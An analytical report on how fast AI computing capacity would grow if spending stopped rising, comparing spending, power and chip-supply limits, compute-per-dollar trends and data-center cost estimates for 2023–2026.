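# How fast AI compute would grow after spending levels off: dollar, power and chip-supply limits

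## What drives the growth of AI compute, and what remains if spending stops rising?

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. It has grown severalfold a year since the early 2020s because buyers have spent more on chips each year and each dollar has bought more capacity. If spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing, but more slowly, because only the gains in capacity per dollar would remain. How much more slowly depends partly on how much of the past growth came from those gains, and partly on whether money, rather than power or chip supply, is the limit.

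### What the figures measure

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for AI computations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Training and running a model require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI trends, and most of the figures in this section are its estimates.

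Accelerators differ widely, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the most common Nvidia chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, expresses each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations as a multiple of the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how much useful work a machine does, sometimes by a lot. Growth in H100-equivalents can therefore miss a good part of what buyers gained. In a November 2026 finding listed under Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for plain 8-bit operations.

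People also use the word "compute" for several different quantities. One is the capacity sold in a year. Another is installed compute, which is all the capacity sold to date minus the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That is a little more than installed compute, because some delivered chips are not yet in a data center and the estimate ignores retirements. The error is small while sales grow this fast. If annual sales multiply by 2.5 every year, the latest two years account for 84% of all capacity ever sold, and few chips that new have been retired.

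The compute of a training run is a total, measured in FLOP, while the capacity of a chip or data center is a speed, measured in FLOP/s. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) rated xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s from 200,000 chips. At that speed the Grok 4 run would take 29 days, and longer in practice, since real workloads fall short of the rated peak. The world's whole stock of chips in January 2026, at full rated speed, could complete it in roughly nine hours. A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest run faster than the world adds chips, by giving the run a larger share of the available chips or more time on them.

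### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, gives the current growth rates. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training them has risen about 3.5x a year. The combined capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

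The last of these depends on the start date. In 2023 quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate, which includes that surge, is 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

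### How much of the growth was money

Growth in compute equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar, so dividing it by one factor gives the other. If compute per training run grows 5x a year and cost per run grows 3.5x, the compute that a dollar of training buys grows by 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4x a year. For chip sales, Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar directly, as a spending-weighted average over the chips sold in each quarter. It has improved about 1.49x a year since 2023 in constant dollars. Dividing the 2.5x annual growth in compute sold by 1.49 gives real spending growth of about 1.7x a year.

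These factors can be converted into shares by counting doublings. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 3.5 is 1.8, so spending accounted for 78% of the growth in training compute. For chips sold since 2024, the same calculation puts spending's share at 56%. This second figure is less reliable than it looks because it combines a capacity trend that starts in 2024 with a performance-per-dollar trend that starts in 2023.

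The mismatch can be avoided by using the quarterly spending on each type of chip, which Epoch AI published alongside its estimate. In 2025 dollars, this spending totaled about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. The average performance per dollar of the chips sold rose by 23% from 2023 to 2024 and by 91% from 2024 to 2025. Multiplying the growth factors for spending and performance per dollar gives each year's growth in capacity.

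| What grew | Total growth | From spending | From compute per dollar | Spending's share, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs, yearly since 2020 | 5x | 3.5x | 1.4x | 78% |
| Capacity of chips sold, yearly since 2024 | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.49x | 56% |
| Capacity of chips sold, 2024 over 2023 | 3.8x | 3.1x | 1.23x | 85% |
| Capacity of chips sold, 2025 over 2024 | 3.1x | 1.6x | 1.91x | 43% |
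| Leading AI supercomputers, yearly 2019–2025 | 2.5x | 1.9x | 1.3x | 70% |

The single-year rows show that growth in 2024 came almost entirely from higher spending. The 3.1x is probably a bit high, because Epoch AI's sales data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, though those makers were a small part of the market. In 2025 better chips contributed more than spending did, because buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. A smooth figure like 1.49x therefore averages long periods of little improvement with sudden jumps. From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year. If spending had been level in that period, with the same chips on sale, the capacity sold would barely have grown.

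The last row comes from Pilz and colleagues, who fitted trends to the machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. They split the growth differently, into 1.6x a year from more chips per machine and 1.6x from faster chips. Under a fixed budget, growth would depend on performance per dollar, which their data imply rose about 1.3x a year, given that hardware cost grew 1.9x a year. This is lower than the 1.6x from faster chips because faster chips cost more. The release price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI.

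On most of these measures, rising spending accounted for more than half of the growth in AI compute. Hardware improvements contributed between 1.3x and 1.5x a year, averaged over several years.

### Spending in 2026

Spending is still rising fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four largest spenders' capital spending plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of late October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In January the plans totaled a little over $640 billion. A Turkish tally, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts the four companies' investment in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, up 93% from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

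Capital spending is only a rough guide to compute. It pays for buildings, electrical equipment, cooling and networks as well as chips, and some of the increase reflects more expensive parts. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* notes that Meta attributed a higher forecast earlier in 2026 to "expectations for higher component pricing". Paying more for the same memory raises spending without adding capacity. Delivery timing also affects spending. Microsoft's $170 billion is $5 billion below its July figure, and Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries from outside suppliers of capacity, so it is not evidence that Microsoft wants less capacity.

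Investors have started to doubt that the rise can last. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* relays a Reuters analysis of the same four companies plus Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending of $556.9 billion exceeded their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, which had not happened since 2011. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one of the big AI cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to raise capital spending.

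That does not show that a plateau is near, since total spending can rise even when one company cuts. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects its capital spending to rise "significantly" again in 2027. Customers do not seem to be cutting back either. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. Still, companies that already spend all their operating cash can double their spending again only if revenue grows very quickly or lenders and shareholders provide the rest. That makes a plateau worth analysing even for readers who do not expect one next year.

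### What counts as a plateau

A spending plateau here means a period in which yearly spending on AI compute stops rising in inflation-adjusted dollars. If a plateau began at the 2026 level, the four companies would still spend more than $700 billion a year, in 2026 prices, on data centers and other capital projects, and the world's stock of compute would keep growing as new chips arrived. The residual growth rate is the factor by which compute grows each year during a plateau, so a rate of 1.4x means 40% growth a year.

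Spending could also level off in two other ways. It could stay flat in cash terms, so that inflation reduced its real value a little each year. The effect would be modest, since Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has improved 45% a year in nominal dollars and 49% in constant ones. Or spending could level off as a share of the economy and keep growing with it, which may be more natural for a mature industry. If the economy grows by 3% a year in real terms, spending does too, and the residual growth rate rises from 1.49x to about 1.53x a year. The difference is small over one year, but after a decade it makes yearly purchases about a third larger.

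Neither case changes the order of magnitude. A larger uncertainty is whether money would be the limit at all. According to the three-limit argument, the growth that remains after spending levels off depends on which input is scarce. If buyers could get all the chips and electricity they wanted and lacked only funds, a constant budget would buy more capacity each year only as fast as compute per dollar improved. If electricity were scarce, a data center operator with a fixed power supply could add capacity only by installing chips that do more with each watt, so growth would follow compute per watt. If chips were scarce, buyers would take everything the factories made, and compute would grow as fast as the world's accelerator output. According to a Stanford course page that applies the same logic to chips, memory, energy and networks, the supply of compute grows only as fast as its slowest-growing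 input.

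## Why would the growth rate depend on which limit binds?

The three-limit argument begins with accounting. Any amount of computing capacity equals the quantity of some input multiplied by the compute that one unit of the input yields:

- compute = dollars × compute per dollar
- compute = watts × compute per watt
- compute = chips × compute per chip

These identities describe the same machines, so they must all give the same total and the same growth rate. For leading AI supercomputers, growth in spending and compute per dollar multiplies to 2.5x a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the machines' power needs rose 2.0x a year and compute per watt 1.34x, which multiply to 2.7x. That is slightly too high because the paper fits each trend separately.

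The identities also hold over short periods. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total compute doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, because the mix moved toward more powerful chips, so compute per chip must have risen by about 21%.

An identity holds whatever the cause of growth, so it cannot explain growth. The argument also requires that, at any time, buyers cannot get more of one of the inputs.

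### The lowest ceiling

Each identity becomes a ceiling once its input has a maximum. If data centers can draw only so many watts, total compute cannot exceed those watts multiplied by compute per watt. The budget and the supply of chips set ceilings in the same way. Actual compute is the lowest of the three:

compute = min(dollars × compute per dollar, watts × compute per watt, chips × compute per chip)

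The binding limit is whichever input allows the least compute. More of the other inputs would not increase compute, because chips cannot run without power and companies cannot buy chips that have not been made.

When one input limits compute, compute grows each year by the growth factor of that input times the growth factor of compute per unit of it. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If the power available to AI kept growing at that pace and compute per watt improved 1.4x a year, close to the 1.34x that Pilz and colleagues measured, the compute that power allows would grow 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1x a year. This is only an illustration. If chips were the scarce input in 2025, the 50% reflects how many chips companies installed, and the power available to them may have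 grown faster or slower.

When the scarce input stops growing, its growth factor is 1, and compute grows only as fast as efficiency improves. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the largest training systems. He estimates that their raw compute was growing 3.55x a year, from about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022 to a planned 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. He argues that when funding stops rising, growth falls to 1.4x a year, the rate at which compute per dollar improves.

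A reply to the post counts chips instead of dollars. It splits near-term growth into 1.35x a year from better hardware, 1.65x from higher chip production and 1.5x from the largest system taking a bigger share of the world's chips. These multiply to about 3.3x, close to Nesov's figure. Once that share stops growing, the commenter expects 1.3x a year from production and 1.2x from hardware, or 1.56x together, compared with Nesov's 1.4x. After ten years, compute would be 85 times higher at 1.56x a year and 29 times higher at 1.4x. The rates differ because Nesov assumes level spending, while the commenter assumes that factories keep expanding and that someone buys what they make.

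Limits on compute growth can be compared only in the same unit. The calculator on the Stanford course page lists chip production growing 45% a year and energy growing 15%, and labels energy the bottleneck. But its chip figure measures computing capacity, while its energy figure measures power. If compute per watt improves 34% a year, 15% more power supports 54% more compute, which makes energy the fastest-growing input on the page instead of the slowest. The calculator is a teaching tool and its rates are not forecasts, but the same mistake is easy to make with real data.

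Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* converts the power and chip limits into FLOP, though for a single training run rather than for all compute. It estimates that a network of US data centers could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Chip production could support about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This falls within the range for power, so either limit could bind first, but power would do so unless its supply came out near the top of the estimate.

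### When one limit replaces another

The Stanford rule also compares the limits' growth rates without accounting for their levels. The lowest limit binds today, so a slow-growing limit has no effect while it is far above the others. If the growth rates persist, the slowest-growing limit eventually becomes the lowest and binds.

The time until the switch follows from the gap between the ceilings and the difference in their growth. Suppose the lower ceiling grows by a factor g₁ a year, while a ceiling k times as high grows by a smaller factor g₂. They meet after

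t = ln k ÷ ln(g₁ ÷ g₂) years.

Suppose the chip ceiling grows 2.5x a year, the recent pace of chip sales, and the power ceiling starts twice as high but grows 2.1x a year. The two meet after ln 2 ÷ ln(2.5 ÷ 2.1), or about four years. Until then the chip ceiling is lower, so compute grows 2.5x a year and power seems not to matter. Afterwards the power ceiling is lower, so compute grows 2.1x a year and extra chip production adds no compute.

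The date of the switch is very sensitive to the inputs. If the power ceiling were only 20% higher than the chip ceiling, the switch would come after one year. If it were twice as high, the switch would take 17 years if the power ceiling grew 2.4x a year, but 14 months if the supply of power stopped growing and the ceiling rose only by the 1.4x a year from efficiency. Even a forecaster who knows both growth rates well cannot say much about when the limit will change with only a rough idea of the gap between the ceilings.

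The formula also shows how soon a spending plateau would affect the amount of compute sold if chips were scarce when it started. Suppose buyers had the money for 30% more chips, at current prices, than factories could make. Once budgets level off, the amount of compute buyers can afford grows only as fast as compute per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates is rising 1.49x a year. If chip output kept growing 2.5x a year, it would catch up in six months, and money would then be the limit. If chip output grew more slowly than 1.49x a year, it would never catch up, and the plateau would not change the amount sold.

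### Yearly additions and installed compute

The lowest-ceiling rule does not distinguish compute added each year from total installed compute. The distinction matters little while sales grow steadily, because both then grow at the same rate, but it matters a great deal when growth changes.

Budgets and chip output limit how much compute can be added each year. A company that spends the same amount every year still adds to the machines it already owns. Electricity limits the total amount of installed compute, because a chip draws power for as long as it runs.

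Installed compute therefore keeps growing quickly for a while after spending levels off. Suppose the compute added each year has long grown 2.5x annually, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard for chips sold since 2024, and that this growth slows to 1.49x when spending levels off, because only compute per dollar still improves. At the start of the plateau, the latest year's additions make up 60% of installed compute. The next year's additions are 1.49 times as large, or 89% of the existing stock, so installed compute grows 1.89x if owners retire nothing.

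| Year of the plateau | Growth of yearly additions | Growth of installed compute, no retirements | Growth of installed compute, 30% retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49x | 1.89x | 1.77x |
| 2 | 1.49x | 1.70x | 1.60x |
| 3 | 1.49x | 1.62x | 1.54x |
| 4 | 1.49x | 1.57x | 1.51x |
| All four years | 4.9x | 8.2x | 6.6x |

If additions had kept growing at 2.5x a year, installed compute would have grown 39-fold over the same four years. The slowdown is large either way, but it appears gradually in installed compute, so someone who watched only that measure might underestimate it at first. The trend in compute per dollar hardly affects first-year growth, which is between 1.82x and 2.00x across Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year. By the fourth year, the range is 1.46x to 1.71x.

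The last column uses a 30% retirement rate from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. The rate is based on failures in the Titan supercomputer, whose chips lasted about 2.8 years on average. Replacement chips installed in 2017 often lasted longer, so 30% may be too high for current hardware. With retirements, growth in installed compute falls toward 1.49x sooner, because old chips make up less of the total.

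A power plateau would slow growth without this delay. Suppose installed compute already uses all the available electricity and has been growing 2.1x a year, so that the last year's net additions make up 52% of the total. If the power supply stops growing and compute per watt improves 1.4x, installed compute can grow by only 40% the next year. Net additions would fall by about a quarter that year, whereas under a dollar plateau yearly additions would rise by 49%. Operators would also have to remove old chips to free power for new ones.

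All of this concerns the world total, but a single company's compute can also grow if its share of that total rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that one AI company might own anywhere from 10% to 40% of the world's data-center AI chips at a given time. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would quadruple a company's compute, equivalent to about 18 months of growth at 2.5x a year. That could keep the largest training runs growing after the world total had slowed, but only once, and it would leave less compute for other users.

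### How prices blur the limits

A shortage usually raises an input's price before buyers have to go without it, which makes it hard to tell one limit from another. The lowest-ceiling rule leaves out this price effect because it treats each input as a fixed quantity that buyers either have or lack.

An input is the binding limit if more of it would increase total compute. Suppose buyers have $200 billion to spend on chips that cost $20,000 per H100-equivalent, enough for 10 million, but factories can make only 8 million. If buyers bid against each other, the price rises to $25,000, at which the budget buys exactly the 8 million available. Another $20 billion would raise the price to $27,500 without adding any compute, at least until chip makers expanded. Chip supply is therefore the binding limit, even though buyers have spent their entire budgets and would say that money was the constraint.

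Compute per dollar therefore depends partly on chip prices, which change with scarcity. Epoch AI's measure uses what buyers pay, including the chip designer's margin, which is relatively high at Nvidia. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10¹². Part of the difference comes from counting Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without the markup an outside customer would pay.

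If yearly spending is flat, compute additions must grow exactly as fast as the compute a dollar buys, whichever limit binds. Suppose buyers keep spending $200 billion a year and chip output grows 1.3x a year. Compute per dollar then rises only 1.3x a year, even if better designs would have allowed 1.49x at a constant margin, and chip makers keep the difference as higher margins. If output grows 1.6x a year instead, prices have to fall faster for all the chips to sell, and compute per dollar rises 1.6x a year until margins are too thin for makers to continue. The past trend in compute per dollar therefore predicts growth under a plateau only if margins stay roughly constant.

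Changes in margins could matter a lot in the first few years of a plateau, but they cannot sustain growth for long. Nesov puts the avoidable chip margin at no more than about 60% of the cost of a complete training system. Removing all of it would let the same budget buy 2.5 times as much compute. That equals less than three years of growth at 1.4x a year, while he expects that repeating the scaling of 2022–2028 would take 22 years.

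A compute shortage can lead to usage limits while posted prices barely move. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* expects AI companies to raise prices eventually, but thinks that for now they prefer to cap how much each customer can use.

Buyers can also replace a scarce input with one that is easier to get. Developers in the United States who face slow grid connections are planning gas-fired generators at their data centers. The IEA finds that reliable on-site supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, because there is no grid to fall back on. In effect, these developers are spending more money to ease a power limit. The extra cost may be acceptable, because land, buildings, cooling, power equipment and construction make up only about a tenth of the cost of a 100,000-chip H100 campus, according to a rough estimate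 in the discussion under Nesov's post. Even doubling the cost of those items would raise the total by about 10%.

But on-site gas power is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster way to power data centers at scale. Only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power perhaps 15–27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030.

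When buyers can substitute one input for another, several limits partly bind at the same time, and compute grows at a rate between those of the ceilings. Suppose a 10% rise in the chip ceiling alone would add about 7% to compute, and a 10% rise in the power ceiling alone about 3%. If the chip ceiling grows 2.5x a year and the power ceiling 2.1x, compute would grow 2.5^0.7 × 2.1^0.3, or about 2.4x a year. Near a switching date, growth would therefore move gradually from one rate to the other, without the sudden change that the simple rule implies.

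### Paying to expand faster

*GATE* does away with the hard ceiling on supply and makes rapid expansion expensive instead. Let x be the capacity that buyers add in a year, as a fraction of the capacity already installed. With the model's default settings, total spending exceeds the normal price of the hardware by a factor of

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x.

The 2 is an adjustment time in years, based on how long chip factories take to build, and the exponent of 4 makes costs rise steeply the faster the stock grows. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs ten times. Buyers can always get compute sooner by paying more, but beyond some speed hardly anyone would, so the effect is almost the same as a fixed ceiling.

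The size of the penalty is doubtful. To keep installed compute growing 2.5x a year while 30% of it wears out, buyers would have to pay about 14 times the normal price under the default settings. No such price rise occurred during the boom. Epoch AI's price for an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, while total sales of AI chips multiplied. One likely reason is that AI chips could use factory capacity built for other products. A commenter on Nesov's post put AI's share of leading-edge production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, at only 5–10% in 2025. The paper's explanation of the formula is also unreliable. It puts the loss at "around 70%" of investment in a simpler case, with an exponent of 2 and an adjustment time of one year, but the equation gives about 27%.

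The formula is still useful for checking the plateau argument, because one result does not depend on the exact settings. If yearly spending is flat and hardware keeps improving, installed compute eventually grows at the same rate as compute per dollar at normal prices, as in the simple version. If installed compute grew more slowly than that, the new compute the fixed budget buys each year would be a rising fraction of the existing stock and growth would speed up, while if it grew faster, the fraction would shrink and growth would slow.

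The path to that rate changes, because a slower expansion carries a smaller penalty and the same budget therefore buys more hardware than before. Under the default settings, the cost factor falls from 14 to just under 6 as growth slows from 2.5x to 1.49x a year. This is a one-time gain, like the loss of chip makers' margins, and it would probably be much smaller in reality because the defaults greatly overstate the penalty.

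How firmly a limit holds also depends on how much time buyers have. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately, while a purchase of up to $1 billion takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a very large data center or power plant costing $10–30 billion takes two to three. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Within those periods, a shortage of chips or power is close to a hard limit, and extra money mostly raises prices. Over five years or more, spending can relieve either shortage if investors commit the money well before the capacity is needed. If spending leveled off, investors would be less willing to commit money that early, which could also slow the growth of chip output and power supply.

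## How fast would compute grow if dollars were the limit?

If money were the only limit and yearly budgets stopped rising, the compute added each year would grow at the same rate as compute per dollar. The most detailed estimate of that rate for AI chips is 1.49x a year, but it is based on three years of data and excludes much of a data center's cost. Estimates that cover more years or more of the cost mostly fall between 1.3x and a little over 1.4x.

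### What a dollar of chips buys

The 1.49x comes from a 2026 study by Epoch AI that covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the study divides the performance of all the chips sold by the amount buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

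Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Each chip has one representative price, converted to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index. Nvidia's products dominate the average because most of the spending went to them.

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters grows 49% a year. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

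After the nearly flat stretch to mid-2024, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips rose from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Once most buyers had switched, the improvement slowed to 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 16–25% in each of the previous four quarters.

### How firm is the 49%?

A trend fitted to 12 quarters with one generation change depends heavily on where the period starts and ends. Refitting the trend to parts of Epoch AI's quarterly table gives 19% a year for the first eight quarters and 83% for the last eight. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives 40%.

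The confidence interval of 36% to 66% does not account for this problem. Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the same 12 quarters, which measures how far they scatter around the trend. Those quarters include only one switch between chip generations, so resampling them cannot measure how much one generation differs from another. If Nvidia's next generation brought half of Blackwell's improvement, or arrived a year late, the growth rate could fall well outside the interval.

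A comparison over a longer period gives some reason to trust the figure anyway. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or 1.49x a year. But part of this gain came from a one-time change in 2017, when Nvidia first added tensor cores, which are circuits for matrix arithmetic.

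Export policy also raised the growth figure. Nvidia sold the H20, a chip with reduced performance, in China to comply with American export rules. It provided about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20 accounted for 10% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and none a year later, which raised average performance per dollar without any technical progress. Excluding the H20 lowers growth between those two quarters from 81% to 66%.

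The study uses near-cost prices for Google's and Amazon's chips, which is a more obvious weakness but has little effect on the trend. Epoch AI's sales table from January 2026 lists Google's TPU v6e at about $4,060 and an H100 at $25,000, although the v6e has 93% of the H100's rated speed. But repeating the fit with only Nvidia's main chips (the A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300) gives 48% a year, almost the same as the full sample.

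Near-cost pricing would matter more if buyers moved away from Nvidia. Shifting a tenth of all spending from Nvidia's chips to chips as cheap as the v6e would raise average performance per dollar by about 16%. A company that designs its own chips could therefore grow its compute faster than the trend for a few years, even on a flat budget. After the switch, its compute growth would again depend on how fast its chips improved.

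### Earlier estimates

Earlier studies found slower growth. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) gave Epoch AI's estimate at the time. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* used a later Epoch AI figure of 39% a year.

An independent estimate comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. It found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Dividing the speed trend by the price trend gives 41% more compute per dollar each year. For 32-bit numbers, whose speed doubled every 1.67 years, the same calculation gives 32%.

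The choice of number format therefore explains some of the disagreement. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which is built on Epoch AI's data, uses 32-bit performance, although modern AI training mostly uses shorter formats. The growth it shows probably understates what AI developers gained.

None of these rates is unusual for computing. The research group AI Impacts estimated in 2019 that performance per dollar for ordinary processors doubled every 2.32 years, or grew 35% a year, a figure Epoch AI lists in an older study of GPU prices. AI chips have improved a little faster, partly because designers could specialize them. The 49% estimate is the highest and covers the shortest period, so about 40% a year seems a safer guess for chips over a decade or more. That rate is within the newer study's confidence interval.

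Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory attached to Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. After adjusting for rising prices, that is an improvement of about 7% a year per dollar. Under a flat budget, work limited by data movement rather than calculation would therefore gain far less than peak ratings suggest. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the recent estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew faster than 8-bit operations points the other way.

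### From chips to whole data centers

A buyer with a fixed budget also has to pay for servers, networks, buildings and electricity. In a comment under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov puts the full cost of a 100,000-chip H100 campus at about $49,000 per chip, made up of $33,800 for servers including the chips, roughly $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for the site. Epoch AI's 2024 price for an H100 is $28,000, about 57% of that total.

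The growth rate then depends on how the cost of the other 43% changes. Suppose a certain amount of compute costs $100, of which $57 pays for chips. A year later, if chips provide 1.49x as much compute per dollar, the chips for that amount of compute cost $38. If everything else still costs $43, the total is $81, and compute per dollar has grown only 1.23x. Growth would slow further each year, to about 1.08x by the fifth, because the costs that don't fall would make up a growing share of the total.

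That case is too pessimistic, since newer chips also need less of everything else for the same compute. The cost of power equipment and cooling depends mostly on how many watts the machines draw. Pilz and colleagues put the growth in compute per watt at 1.34x a year for leading supercomputers. If all the other costs for the same compute fell by that factor, the $43 would fall to $32, the total would be $70, and compute per dollar would rise 1.42x.

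Cost estimates for two chip generations support a rate in that region. In June 2026, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt data center would cost $47.3 billion with Rubin systems, up from $40.5 billion with Blackwell (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). The same gigawatt would support 2.1 times as much compute, so each billion dollars would buy 189.3 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) instead of 105.5, a gain of 79%. The article labels the compute totals as 16-bit performance, but they match the number of racks multiplied by each rack's 8-bit rate. The ratio between the generations is the same either way.

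To turn this into a yearly rate, we need the time between the generations. Sales of the GB200, the first Blackwell system in Epoch AI's data, began in the last quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Rubin's first quarter of production shipments ended in October 2026. The two quarters are about 22 months apart, so compute per data-center dollar grew about 1.38x a year. This estimate compares only two points, one of which is a broker's cost forecast, but it covers the full cost of a data center.

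In a similar check in *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated full costs of about $45,000 for each H100 in a 2024 training system and $55,000 for each Blackwell chip in a 2026 system. A Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so compute per dollar rose about 1.42x a year.

| Estimate | What the price covers | Period | Growth in compute per dollar, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
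| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nvidia chips at release prices | to 2025 | 1.41x |
| Rahman | Leading AI hardware | to 2024 | 1.3x |
| Pilz and colleagues | Hardware of leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.3x |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Complete training systems | 2024–2026 | 1.42x |
| Bernstein, from 卜 | Whole data centers | 2024–2026 | 1.38x |

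In Bernstein's breakdown, buildings, land, and mechanical and electrical equipment account for about $15 billion of the $47.3 billion, or 32%, three times the share in Nesov's rough estimate for an H100 campus. Rubin chips, at $55,000 each, account for only 30%, or 38% with their memory, which Bernstein counts separately, so the price of the chip has become a poor guide to the price of computing capacity.

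Electricity is a small part of the cost. At a fairly high price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a year's power for the same data center costs $1.3 billion. Depreciation (the cost of the equipment and buildings wearing out) is about $7.9 billion a year over a six-year life, so power is about 14% of the two together. Including it in a fixed budget would hardly change the growth rate, as long as electricity prices stayed level and compute per watt kept improving.

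During a long plateau, operators could also spend less on sites, because buildings last longer than servers. An operator could replace old machines in an existing site and pay mainly for new racks. On Bernstein's figures, racks account for $32.3 billion of the total cost, so a given budget would buy up to 46% more compute in a site already paid for. The real saving would be smaller, because each Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts and older halls may need new power and cooling equipment. The saving would also come only once, as owners moved from building new sites to refilling old ones.

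### What memory prices did in 2026

Memory became much more expensive after the period covered by Epoch AI's data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) reports that contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. Analysts expected another 58–63% increase in the second quarter. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months.

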